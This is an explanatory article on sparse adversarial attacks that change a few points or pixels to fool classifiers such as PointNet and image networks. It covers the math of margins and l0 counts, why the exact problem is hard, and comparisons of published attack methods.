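# Adversarial attacks that change as few input points as possible

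## What it means to change a classifier's answer by altering a few points

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Many such attacks change the whole input by amounts too small to notice, but sparse attacks alter only a few points. A point is one pixel of an image or one 3D coordinate in a point cloud, which is the set of surface positions that a depth camera or laser scanner records. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (Kim, Hua and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which PointNet, a widely used neural network for point clouds, correctly classifies a cloud of 1,024 points as a bed. Moving 15 of the points, about 1.5%, makes PointNet classify the cloud as a glass box, even though the other 1,009 points still trace out a bed.

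### Classifiers and attackers

A classifier computes one score for each class on its list and returns the class with the highest score. What matters to an attacker is the margin, which is the score for the true class minus the highest score for any other class. Write $F_c(P)$ for the score of class $c$ on input $P$, and $c^*$ for the true class. Then the margin is

$$m(P) = F_{c^*}(P) - \max_{c \neq c^*} F_c(P).$$

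The classifier's answer is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. An attack starts from a correctly classified $P$ and searches for an adversarial example, which is a $P'$ close to $P$ with $m(P') < 0$. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "close" should mean and how to search well.

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates their use against spam filters to 2004, and credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 that gradients make them easy to find. For an attacker, a gradient measures how fast a score rises or falls as each number in the input changes. Engineers use gradients to adjust a network's weights during training, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

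Attacks differ in the attacker's goal and knowledge of the model. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. The attack on the bed was untargeted, so "bathtub" would have served as well as "glass box". A targeted attack must produce a specific wrong class chosen in advance, which is usually harder. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its training data, though in practice most of these attacks use the gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. The attacker can then probe the model with many queries, or build the adversarial example on a different model and hope that it transfers. White-box access is a strong assumption, but the main reason to study it, according to NIST, is that it tests a system against the worst case.

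### How a cloud differs from an image

A pixel has a fixed place in a grid and a value within fixed bounds, so changing it means choosing another value in that range. A point cloud has no grid, and its points have no order, so a file that lists a bed's 1,024 points in reverse still describes the same bed. A point has only a position, so changing it means moving it, and it can move any distance in any direction.

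An attacker can also add points to a cloud or remove them, which is not possible with the pixels of a fixed-size image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) sorts attacks into those that shift, add or drop points. The attack on the bed shifts points, and the vector by which each point moves is called its displacement.

Naderi and Bajić also suggest that adversarial examples are typically easier to make in two dimensions than in three because the input space is smaller. In the usual experiments, however, images do not have a smaller input space than point clouds. A cloud of 1,024 points is a list of 3,072 numbers, the same number as in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image and far fewer than in an ordinary photograph. If clouds are harder to attack, the cause must be something else, perhaps how networks process them.

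### How PointNet reads a cloud

The lack of order is a problem for neural networks, which normally take their inputs in a fixed sequence. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) solved it with a three-step design.

1. A small network $h$ takes the three coordinates of a single point and computes $K$ numbers from them, the point's features. The same network, with the same weights, processes every point separately. In the standard version $K$ is 1,024.
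2. For each feature, PointNet keeps the largest value that any point of the cloud attains and discards the rest. This is max-pooling. A maximum does not depend on the order in which one reads the list, so neither does the result.
3. A second network, $\gamma$, computes the class scores from the $K$ maxima.

In symbols, for a cloud $P = \{p_1, \dots, p_N\}$,

$$u_j = \max_{i = 1, \dots, N} h_j(p_i) \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, K, \qquad F(P) = \gamma(u_1, \dots, u_K).$$

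The second step discards most of what the first step computed, so an attacker should look there. Suppose a cloud has three points with two features each, where A has features (0.9, 0.1), B has (0.3, 0.8) and C has (0.5, 0.6). The maxima are 0.9, from A, and 0.8, from B. C supplies neither, so deleting it leaves the class scores unchanged.

A and B are the critical points of this cloud, the points whose features survive max-pooling and so determine the output. An attacker can change the input to $\gamma$ by moving a critical point, or by moving another point so that it sets a new maximum. If B moves so that its second feature drops to 0.2, C's value of 0.6 becomes the maximum. If C instead moves so that its second feature rises to 1.5, C becomes critical and B no longer affects the output.

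Qi and colleagues prove that, in general, the output stays the same as long as every critical point remains in place and no other point exceeds the existing maxima. They also prove that a cloud has at most $K$ critical points, since each of the $K$ maxima needs only one point to supply it. With 1,024 features and 1,024 points, however, this limit allows every point to be critical.

Experiments suggest that the critical points are fewer. When Qi and colleagues plotted them, the points traced something like the skeleton of the object. When the researchers removed half the points of each cloud at random, accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points. In a similar test, the accuracy of VoxNet, an older network that divides space into small cubes, fell from 86.3% to 46.0%.

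These figures show that PointNet is robust to random damage, which removes points regardless of their importance. When a critical point is lost, a neighbour with nearly the same features can often take its place. An attacker, however, chooses which points to move and where to put them, and can make PointNet misclassify the bed by moving only fifteen, even though it still classifies the bed correctly after many points are lost at random.

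The theorem covers the simpler design described above. The full PointNet also has two small networks that realign the cloud and its features before pooling, which raise its accuracy from 87.1% to 89.2%. These networks take the whole cloud as input, so moving one point can change the features of points that did not move.

### Measuring an attack

The ℓ0 count is the number of points that differ between the original and the altered input:

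$$\|P' - P\|_0 = \#\{\, i : p'_i \neq p_i \,\}.$$

A point that moves along all three axes counts once, and so does a pixel that changes in all its colour channels. The ℓ0 count for the bed is 15. The set of points that an attack changes is its support, and the largest number that it may change is its budget, $k$. Since a cloud has no order, the formula requires a record of which altered point came from which original. This record is easy to keep when an attack shifts points. When an attack adds points, researchers count the additions.

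The count ignores distance altogether. A point that moves by a hair and a point that flies off to the far side of the room each add one to it. Researchers therefore report at least one measure of how far the altered cloud lies from the original, and for clouds there are two common choices. Both start from the distance between a point and the nearest point of the other cloud, $d(p, Q) = \min_{q \in Q} \|p - q\|_2$. The Chamfer distance averages these distances over each cloud and combines the two averages. Kim and colleagues combine them by taking the larger:

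$$D_C(P, P') = \max\left\{ \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} d(p, P'), \; \frac{1}{|P'|} \sum_{p' \in P'} d(p', P) \right\}.$$

The Hausdorff distance takes the single largest of these distances in place of the average:

$$D_H(P, P') = \max\left\{ \max_{p \in P} d(p, P'), \; \max_{p' \in P'} d(p', P) \right\}.$$

One stray point hardly affects an average over 1,024 points, but it can determine the Hausdorff distance by itself. Both measures can compare clouds with different numbers of points, so they can be used for attacks that add or drop points.

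Different papers use these names for different formulas. Naderi and Bajić define the Chamfer distance as a sum of squared distances in both directions, and mention averaging as an option. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, also square the distances, but measure only from the altered cloud to the original. Squaring alone turns a distance of 0.01 into 0.0001. If two papers use different formulas, their Chamfer values may not be comparable.

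Two percentages describe how often an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose classification the attack changes (for a targeted attack, changes to the chosen class). Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier gets right and continues to get right under attack. If the attacker goes only after inputs that the classifier had right to begin with, the two are linked:

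$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{ordinary accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

The condition that the classifier was right before the attack matters. If every wrong answer after the attack counted as a success, an attack that changes nothing would score 27% against a classifier that is right on 73% of its test inputs.

### The two test sets

Nearly all experiments on point clouds use one of two collections. The older is ModelNet40, a 40-category subset of ModelNet, which Wu, Song and colleagues (2014) built from computer-aided design models for *3D ShapeNets*. It has 12,311 shapes, such as aeroplanes, chairs and bottles, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points evenly from the surface of each shape and rescale the cloud to a standard size. PointNet's accuracy of 89.2% is for this test set.

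The shapes in ModelNet40 are complete and free of noise, unlike the data any scanner produces. *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (Uy, Pham and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced ScanObjectNN, a dataset of 2,902 objects in 15 categories taken from scans of real rooms. Its point clouds have holes where the scanner's view was blocked, uneven density and, in most versions, pieces of floor or neighbouring furniture. Networks trained on ModelNet40 all scored below 50% on the real objects, even with the background removed. PointNet trained on the scans reached 79.2% on isolated objects, 73.3% on objects with background, and 68.2% on the hardest version, which also shifts, rotates and rescales the box that cuts each object out of its scene.

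Kim and colleagues run their attack on both test sets. They use the version of ScanObjectNN with background, which they call the most challenging, although Uy and colleagues' figures contradict this. That version is still much closer to what a robot would encounter than a clean design model is.

### The first dense attacks

The first dense attacks on point cloud networks put no limit on how many points could move. Xiang and colleagues adapted a method for attacking image classifiers. They minimised a weighted sum of two terms, one that falls to zero once the target class has the highest score and one that grows with the overall size of the displacements. They then searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. They took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest ModelNet40 classes and tried to get each object classified as each of the nine other classes. All 2,250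 attacks succeeded. The altered bottles in their illustrations are almost impossible to tell from the originals.

Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, used a simpler attack that moves the points along the gradient of the network's error. A single step changed PointNet's answer for 58.8% of the ModelNet40 clouds that it had classified correctly, and ten steps changed it for 90.1%. Since PointNet classified about 90% of the clouds correctly before the attack, its robust accuracy against ten steps works out at roughly 9%. Ten steps succeeded 96.4% of the time against PointNet++, a successor that groups neighbouring points before pooling. The paper also tests an early sparse attack, which picks one point at each of ten steps and so changes at most ten. It succeeded 56.4% of the time against PointNet but only 9.8% of the time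 against PointNet++.

An attack that shifts most or all of the points counts as dense, even if most of them barely move. When Kim and colleagues re-ran the method of Xiang and colleagues in an untargeted version, it moved 967 of the 1,024 points on average. In the original experiments, however, about 80% of the points moved by less than 0.005, on a scale where the object has size 1. The ℓ0 count includes all of these tiny movements, although a minority of the points accounted for most of the total movement. This is expected with max-pooling, because a point that supplies no maximum has a gradient of zero. Liu and colleagues observe that their own attacks cannot move such points for that reason.

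The success of dense attacks also depended heavily on the particular network. Of the clouds that Xiang and colleagues made by shifting points, only 3.9% also fooled PointNet++, and only 5.5% fooled a second PointNet with different random starting weights. Liu and colleagues' attacks transferred more often, with 14.7% of ten-step successes and 30.6% of single-step successes on PointNet also fooling PointNet++. Even so, a white-box success rate near 100% gives little indication of how well an attack works when the attacker cannot see the model.

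### Why limit the number of points

Researchers have three main reasons for moving only a few points, even though this restriction makes an attack harder and moving every point slightly works well.

One reason to study sparse attacks is that they resemble sensor faults. A depth camera or laser scanner produces stray points at edges and on shiny surfaces. A fault could easily put fifteen points in the wrong place, but it is hard to imagine one that would shift a thousand points by tiny, coordinated amounts. A sparse attack therefore gives an upper limit on the harm that a small fault could do. It does not measure how likely that harm is, because the attack searches for the worst fifteen points and the worst places to put them, and a fault does not. Kim and colleagues report that their altered scans are indistinguishable from ordinary noise, but they base this on looking at examples and did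 not simulate a scanner.

Another reason is physical feasibility. NIST describes physical attacks that already work on image classifiers, including printed spectacle frames that defeat face recognition and black and white stickers that defeat a road-sign classifier. Nobody can reshape the entire surface of a bed by fractions of a millimetre, but someone might attach a few small objects to it. Kim and colleagues argue that their result makes physical attacks on point clouds look practical, since only a few per cent of the points need to change. This conclusion seems premature, because the displaced points have to sit at exact positions, sometimes in empty space, and a scanner would have to record a point at each of them while still recording the rest of the object as before. Changing fewer points makes it easier to produce the displaced ones but does little to keep the rest of the scan the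 same.

The last reason is scientific and applies even when there is no attacker. If changing fifteen points is enough to alter the answer, we can learn something from those points about what the answer depended on. For PointNet, one can check this against the critical points. Kim and colleagues found that about half of the points their method selects are critical, and that about 80% are critical or very close to a critical point, although the method starts from a random selection and makes no use of critical points. How impressive this is depends on how many of the cloud's points are critical, since if half were, a random choice would also select about half critical points. An advantage of sparse attacks is that one can also run them on other networks, which may have no single pooling step from which to read off a list of critical points, and see which points they select.

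## The fewest-points problem and why it is hard to solve exactly

Moving 15 points of the bed was enough to change PointNet's classification, but a better attack might have needed only 14. The best possible attack depends on what the attacker is minimising, and researchers use three formulations of that goal.

### Three formulations

The most direct formulation asks for the smallest count that changes the answer:

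$$\min_{P'} \; \|P' - P\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(P') < 0.$$

In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) state the problem this way for images and also require every pixel value to stay within its valid range.

Another formulation fixes the budget $k$ and asks how low the margin can go:

$$m^*(k) = \min_{P'} \; m(P') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|P' - P\|_0 \le k.$$

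The third puts everything into one weighted sum. This is the version that Kim and colleagues use for point clouds:

$$\min_{P'} \; \lambda_1 \|P' - P\|_0 + \lambda_2 D(P, P') + \max\{0, m(P')\}.$$

Here $D$ is a distance such as Chamfer or Hausdorff, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the penalties for changing one more point and for distorting the shape. The last term is the margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced for attacks on images. It equals the margin while the classifier is right and zero once it is wrong, so pushing a successful attack further does not reduce this term.

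The weights need care, because a large penalty on the number of moved points can make leaving the cloud unchanged the best solution. Kim and colleagues use $\lambda_1 = 0.15$ and define the scores as probabilities, so the margin loss never exceeds 1. The objective is therefore at most 1 for an unchanged cloud and at least 1.05 when seven points move. An exact solution would never move more than six points, yet the attack on the bed moves 15. The method can exceed six because it minimises a softened sum in which a selected point may count as less than one.

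*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024), an attack on images, avoids the problem by dividing the number of changed values by the size of the input, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and adding a penalty of 1 whenever the classifier is still right. The sum is then at most 1 for every successful attack and more than 1 for every failed one. If the count is exact, the sum is smallest for the successful attack that changes the fewest values.

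Solving the budget version also solves the smallest-count version. Anything an attacker can do with $k$ points is also allowed with $k + 1$, so $m^*(k)$ never rises as $k$ grows. The smallest $k$ at which it drops below zero is the smallest count that changes the answer. A binary search over the range from 1 to 1,024 finds this $k$ in about ten steps, assuming $m^*(k)$ can be computed exactly.

### Why a curve says more than an average

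Solving the problem for every input in a test set gives the smallest number of points that must be changed in each. One can then plot the attack success rate against the number of points the attack may change. Many papers report only the average or median count, which can hide how much the counts vary between inputs.

In the *σ-zero* experiments on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, which of two attacks was stronger depended on the pixel budget, a difference that can't be seen from their medians. Against one network, an attack called VFGA needed a median of 27 pixels and another called FMN needed 29. With a budget of 24 pixels, VFGA succeeded on 43.6% of the images and FMN on 35.9%, but with a budget of 50, FMN succeeded on 93.7% and VFGA on 82.4%.

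A median can also hide how often an attack fails. On a network for small colour photographs, FMN and an attack called BB both had a median of 33 changed colour values, counted individually rather than by pixel. With an unlimited budget, FMN succeeded on every image, but BB succeeded on 58.6%. A mean over only the successes would be even more misleading, because an attack that works only on easy inputs would get a low mean.

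*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks, therefore scores each attack by the area under its whole curve of robust accuracy against budget.

### Why gradients cannot reduce a count

Dense attacks succeed by following the gradient of the margin, but the number of changed points has no useful gradient. A moved point adds one to the count however far it is from its original position, and adds nothing only once it is exactly back. The slope of the count is therefore zero everywhere except at that jump, where it is undefined, so it gives the attacker no information about which points to put back.

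Trying every possible selection of points would take far too long. Kim and colleagues' method changes about 4% of the points, and there are about $3.4 \times 10^{66}$ ways to choose 36 points out of 1,024. A computer that checked a billion selections per second would need about $10^{40}$ times the age of the universe, and it would also have to work out where to move the points in each selection.

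A problem with a huge number of possible selections is not always hard, though, because sometimes one can find the best selection without checking the others.

### A case that sorting solves

If the classifier is linear, its margin is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, so each point contributes to the margin independently of the others. For example, suppose an input has five points and a margin of 1.0, and changing each point as harmfully as the rules allow lowers the margin by 0.5, 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. These amounts are the points' gains.

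Since gains simply add up, the best use of a budget is to take the largest ones:

| Budget $k$ | Total gain | Lowest margin $m^*(k)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 1.35 | −0.35 |

Three points are enough, and no pair has a total gain above 0.8, so three is the minimum. Sorting establishes this without trying all 31 possible selections. With more than two classes, the attacker repeats the procedure for each wrong class and keeps the smallest answer.

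The example needs a limit on how far each value can change, which pixels have but points in space do not. Without a limit, an attacker could move a single point far enough to overcome any margin of a linear classifier, so the smallest count would always be one. This is a reason to keep a distance term, or a cap on displacement, when posing the problem for point clouds.

### A case that defeats sorting

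PointNet is not linear, and its max-pooling step alone is enough to make the method fail. Suppose a classifier pools two features, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and has the margin $u_1 + u_2 - 0.6$. Points A and B both have 0.9 on the first feature, and every other point has at most 0.2. Point C has 0.1 on the second feature, and every other point has zero. The margin is 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.4. For simplicity, assume the attacker can lower a point's features but not raise them.

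Moving only A or only B changes nothing, because the other point still supplies the maximum of 0.9. Moving only C removes the 0.1 and lowers the margin to 0.3. Moving both A and B lowers $u_1$ to 0.2 and the margin to −0.3, which changes the answer.

The smallest count is therefore two. An attacker who ranks the points by individual gain puts C first, at 0.1, and leaves A and B tied at zero with every useless point in the cloud. If the attacker can change only two points, changing C and any other point brings the margin no lower than 0.3.

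Near-ties between neighbouring points should be common, though exact ties are rare in practice. If A has 0.90 and B has 0.89, the gradient for A is large, although lowering A alone reduces the maximum by only 0.01, and the gradient for B is zero. Some attacks try to estimate such joint effects from the network's Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives. Checking every pair directly is also feasible, since 1,024 points form 523,776 pairs. But three points might share a feature, and there are more than 178 million triples.

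### What NP-hardness does and does not establish

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe none exists.

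Kim and colleagues describe minimizing their weighted sum as NP-hard in general, citing Natarajan's *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems* (1995). Natarajan proved that a different problem is NP-hard, that of finding the vector $x$ with the fewest non-zero entries such that $\|Ax - b\|_2 \le \epsilon$, given a matrix $A$, a vector $b$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. In *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues adapt his construction to the version that adds the number of non-zero entries to the objective as a penalty. Both results concern linear systems and involve no classifier, so they make it plausible that the attack is hard to solve exactly but do not prove it.

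Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) give a more direct proof in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They ask whether flipping at most $k$ yes-or-no inputs can change a model's answer. They solve this problem for linear classifiers by sorting, much as in the table above, and show that it is NP-hard for neural networks with several layers.

The proof turns the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard, into an attack on a network. In this problem, a government wants to place guards in as few towns as possible so that every road between towns has a guard at one end or the other. The network has one input per town, set to 1 if the town has a guard and 0 if not, and it outputs 1 only if every road has a guard. Barceló and colleagues show that such a network can always be built quickly. When all the inputs are 0, the output is 0, and the smallest number of flips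 that changes it is the smallest number of guards. With three towns that are all joined to each other, any single flip leaves one road unguarded, so the answer is two. A fast, exact attack that worked on every network would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly.

The theorem is about the worst case. It uses networks built to be difficult, and their inputs are yes-or-no values rather than the coordinates of a point cloud. It doesn't settle whether the problem is easier for a particular trained PointNet. If the experts are right, though, it rules out a fast method that is guaranteed to find the smallest count on every network.

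### Ways round the difficulty

Practical attacks try to change few points without guaranteeing the minimum. They rank the points, relax the problem, or search, and many combine these methods.

Ranking methods score each point by its apparent influence and change the highest-scoring ones. *AutoAdversary* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes most earlier pixel attacks as repeating this cycle, with a hand-made rule for scoring the pixels and a separate step for attacking the chosen ones. Ranking is quick, but it misses pairs like A and B. Choosing one point at a time and rescoring after each choice helps only partly, because poor early choices can spoil the result, as Croce and Hein point out. For linear systems, Natarajan proved a limit on how many entries a step-by-step method uses, but the limit depends on properties of the matrix $A$, so it does not carry over to a neural network.

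Relaxation replaces the yes-or-no choice of points with continuous quantities that gradients can adjust. In the most common version, each point gets a number $a_i$ between 0 and 1 that scales its change, and the attacker penalises the sum of these numbers, known as their ℓ1 norm. This penalty has the same slope all the way down to zero, so it keeps pushing small values until they reach zero, whereas a squared penalty pushes less as the value shrinks. However, the sum doesn't count how many points change. Ten points with $a_i = 0.1$ add the same penalty as one with $a_i = 1$, so the best solution of the relaxed problem may not be the best solution of the original.

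A smooth stand-in for the count stays closer to it. *σ-zero* replaces each changed value's contribution of 1 by

$$\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the size of the change. A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996, a change of 0.1 contributes 0.91 and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. This function has a gradient, but used alone it left tiny changes on every input value. Cinà and colleagues therefore also reset all changes below a threshold, which they raise when the attack is succeeding and lower when it is not. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a similar smoothed count and comes with a proof that the algorithm converges to a stationary point. At such a point no small adjustment brings an immediate improvement, but a quite different selection of pixels might still do better.

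An attacker can also let every point change and then cut back. After each gradient step, the attacker keeps the $k$ largest changes and resets the rest, so with a budget of two, changes of 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.9, 0, 0.5 and 0. For pixels, Croce and Hein show how to compute exactly the image within the budget that is closest to the result of the gradient step. But that image may not have the lowest margin, since the change of 0.3 may have reduced the margin more than the change of 0.5. *SegPAR* (2026), which proposes an attack on image segmentation, describes this approach as prone to getting stuck in local optima.

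Search tries whole selections and keeps the ones that lower the margin. It needs only the model's outputs, and because it tests points together, it can find a pair like A and B by chance, though a random selection of 36 points out of 1,024 contains both only about once in 830 tries. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) treats every attack that limits the number of pixels, with or without gradients, as a local search over which pixels to change and what values to give them. On that view, any of these attacks can stop at a selection that only a larger rearrangement would improve.

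### Reported counts are upper bounds

None of these methods proves that its answer is the minimum. If an attack succeeds by changing 15 points, the minimum could be any number from 1 to 15. A failed attack doesn't prove that the input is safe at that budget, since a better attack might succeed. The measured success rate at a given budget is therefore a lower bound on the share of inputs that are vulnerable, and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

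An attack can change far more pixels than it needs to. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025) compares three solvers on the same network and the same 100 MNIST images. The solvers changed about 11, 17 and 29 pixels on average. Those with averages of 11 and 29 used the same penalty method and differed only in the routine for its inner steps. In the *σ-zero* experiments, the median for one MNIST network ranged from 16 to 469 pixels, depending on the attack. Someone who had only the weakest attack would conclude that fooling this network takes more than half of the image's 784 pixels. That attack and the next weakest, with a median of 49, both minimise an ℓ1 norm, so comparing pixel counts puts them at a disadvantage, but their results show how far the solution to a relaxed problem can be from the solution to the original.

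In *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, Jokar and Pfetsch compute true minima for small linear systems and use them to judge faster methods. Their exact method, branch-and-cut, discards whole groups of selections once it has proved that they cannot contain the best one. For image classifiers, *AttackBench* uses the best known results instead of true minima. Cinà and colleagues run more than 100 attack implementations, keep the smallest successful change that any of them finds for each image, and score every attack against these changes. An attack gets a perfect score by matching the best known result on every image, but a better attack could still find smaller changes.

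## Few-pixel attacks on images

Researchers have studied few-pixel attacks on images since 2015, longer than they have studied attacks on point clouds. Images are also an easier place to start because pixels cannot move, so the attacker only chooses which ones to change and what colour to give each. Most tests use two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels (1,024 in total). ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and researchers usually crop its images to 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total).

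### The early attacks

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which tries to make a classifier output a chosen target class. At each step, the attack computes how a slight increase in each input value would change every class score. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that the attack rules out any value whose increase would lower the target's score or raise the combined scores of the other classes. It multiplies the two effects for each remaining value, so a value that raises the target's score at a rate of 0.3 and lowers the others at a combined rate of 0.2 has a saliency of 0.06. The attack changes the most salient values and recomputes the map, repeating this until the classifier outputs the target class or the attack reaches its limit on changes.

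*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) used new attacks to defeat a defence called defensive distillation. Its ℓ0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with a dense attack that may change every pixel. It multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributes, then restores the pixels that contribute least. It repeats both steps on the remaining pixels until the dense attack fails, and returns the last successful image. Restored pixels cannot be changed again, so the method cannot correct a bad early choice.

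Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, tested how often changing a single pixel is enough to fool a classifier. Their attack needs only the classifier's output probabilities. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the attack starts with 400 candidates, each with five numbers: two for a pixel's position and three for its new colour. It then uses differential evolution, which creates a new candidate by adding a scaled difference between two existing candidates to a third. The new candidate replaces an old one if it results in a lower probability for the true class. After many rounds, the attack uses the best remaining candidate.

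A one-pixel attack succeeded on 68.36% of the test images in a version of CIFAR-10 from the competition site Kaggle, and on 16.04% of ImageNet test images. On ImageNet, the network gave the wrong class an average probability of only 22.91%. The Kaggle figure looks unusually high. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) lists success rates of 64% to 72% for three networks on the Kaggle version, but only 23% to 35% on the original CIFAR-10. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) uses the same method but counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, and describes this as a change from the earlier work. The rates reported for the original attack may therefore include some images that the network had already misclassified.

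*SparseFool* (2018) returned to using gradients. It first runs a dense attack to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. It treats the boundary there as a flat plane, which makes the problem almost as easy as the linear case that sorting solves. The attack changes the input value with the most influence until the image crosses the plane or the value reaches its limit, then moves on to the next value. If the real boundary curves away and the classifier's answer stays the same, the attack repeats from the new image. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), a thesis that includes the SparseFool experiments, reports that the attack changed an average of 0.21% of the pixels on ImageNet, or about 105, and took 7 seconds per image.

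CornerSearch, one of two attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2019, sets each pixel in turn to each of the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are either fully off or fully on. For a CIFAR-10 image this means 8,192 trials. The attack ranks the trials by how far they push the classifier towards a wrong class, keeps the best 100, and draws random combinations from them, with the first entry 199 times as likely to be drawn as the last. It tries 1,000 combinations of two pixels for each class, then 1,000 of three, and so on up to 50. Testing combinations avoids JSMA's early commitment to particular pixels, but a pixel that helps only when others also change may never enter the list.

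The other attack, PGD<sub>0</sub>, follows the gradient and keeps only the changes to $k$ pixels after every step (see the previous section). Croce and Hein ran it for 20 steps from each of ten random starts. They left it out of the following comparison because it requires $k$ to be fixed in advance. The comparison covers the first 1,000 test images of each collection and one network design without a defence.

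| Attack | MNIST: success | MNIST: median pixels | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 99.6% | 46 | 100% | 47 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | 87.9% | 44 | 100% | 11 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| CornerSearch | 97.4% | 7 | 99.6% | 2 |

CornerSearch needed the fewest pixels even though it is a black-box attack and the other three use gradients. On another undefended CIFAR-10 network, with at most ten pixels changed, robust accuracy was 2.2% under CornerSearch, 7.0% under PGD<sub>0</sub> and 57.0% under SparseFool. CornerSearch's exhaustive first stage is slow on larger images. On a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, the attack took about 55 times as long as SparseFool. It changed a median of 50 pixels, compared with 101 for SparseFool, but it failed on about 7% of the images and SparseFool failed on none.

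These medians reflect the network as much as the attack. SparseFool's median on MNIST was 12 pixels here, but it was 469 in the previous section, where Cinà and colleagues used a network trained to resist dense attacks.

### σ-zero

Later attacks make better use of gradients. σ-zero, whose smoothed count the previous section introduced, looks for the smallest successful change and does not need a budget. It starts from the original image and usually runs for 1,000 iterations, each with four steps:

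1. It computes the gradient of the margin loss plus the smoothed count, and rescales it so that its largest entry is 1.
2. It moves the input values against this gradient and clips them to their valid range. The step size starts at 1 and shrinks as the attack goes on.
3. It resets every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3.
4. If the classifier is now wrong, it raises the threshold slightly, and otherwise it lowers it. It also stores the image if this is the successful one with the fewest changes so far.

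On the first iteration, only input values whose gradient is at least 30% of the largest can stay changed after the reset, so the attack is sparse from the start. After that, it pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer while the classifier is still right, and reduces the smoothed count once the classifier is wrong.

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with other attacks that search for the smallest change. On ResNet-18, a standard ImageNet network, σ-zero changed a median of 5 out of 150,528 values. The closest competitor, a version of the BB attack that starts from an image the network already misclassifies, changed a median of 7 and took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero. On one CIFAR-10 network trained against dense attacks, the median was 11 for σ-zero and 16 for the BB attack.

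However, σ-zero minimises the number of changed colour values, not pixels, and giving a pixel a completely new colour changes three values. Three changes in one pixel therefore count the same as one change in each of three pixels, although the second option alters three times as many pixels.

This may explain part of σ-zero's weak results in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which allows attacks to change 20 pixels on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against dense attacks. σ-zero left robust accuracies of 19% to 37%, compared with 5% to 14% for the best combination of older attacks. On ImageNet with 50 pixels, the gap was much smaller, and on one network σ-zero did slightly better than the combination, leaving a robust accuracy of 6.9% compared with 7.6%.

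### Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, start from a pixel budget and separate the two decisions the attacker has to make. Their attack stores a colour change for every pixel, including those it is not currently altering, and a mask that says which pixels to alter. If $p$ holds the colour changes and $m$ is the mask, with 1 for a chosen pixel and 0 for any other, the change to the image is

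$$\delta = p \odot m,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries pixel by pixel.

The colours are easy to optimise with gradients, but the mask is not, because it contains only zeros and ones. The attack therefore gives each pixel a continuous score, adjusts the scores by gradient, and sets the mask to 1 for the $k$ pixels with the highest scores. If $k = 2$ and four pixels have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, the first two are in the mask. If a gradient step then raises the third score to 0.75, the third pixel replaces the second.

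Like the count of changed points, this selection has no useful gradient, so Zhong and Liu skip it when computing the gradient for the scores and treat the mask as if it varied smoothly. The mask can still get stuck, so the attack draws new random scores if the mask stays the same for three iterations in a row and the attack has not succeeded.

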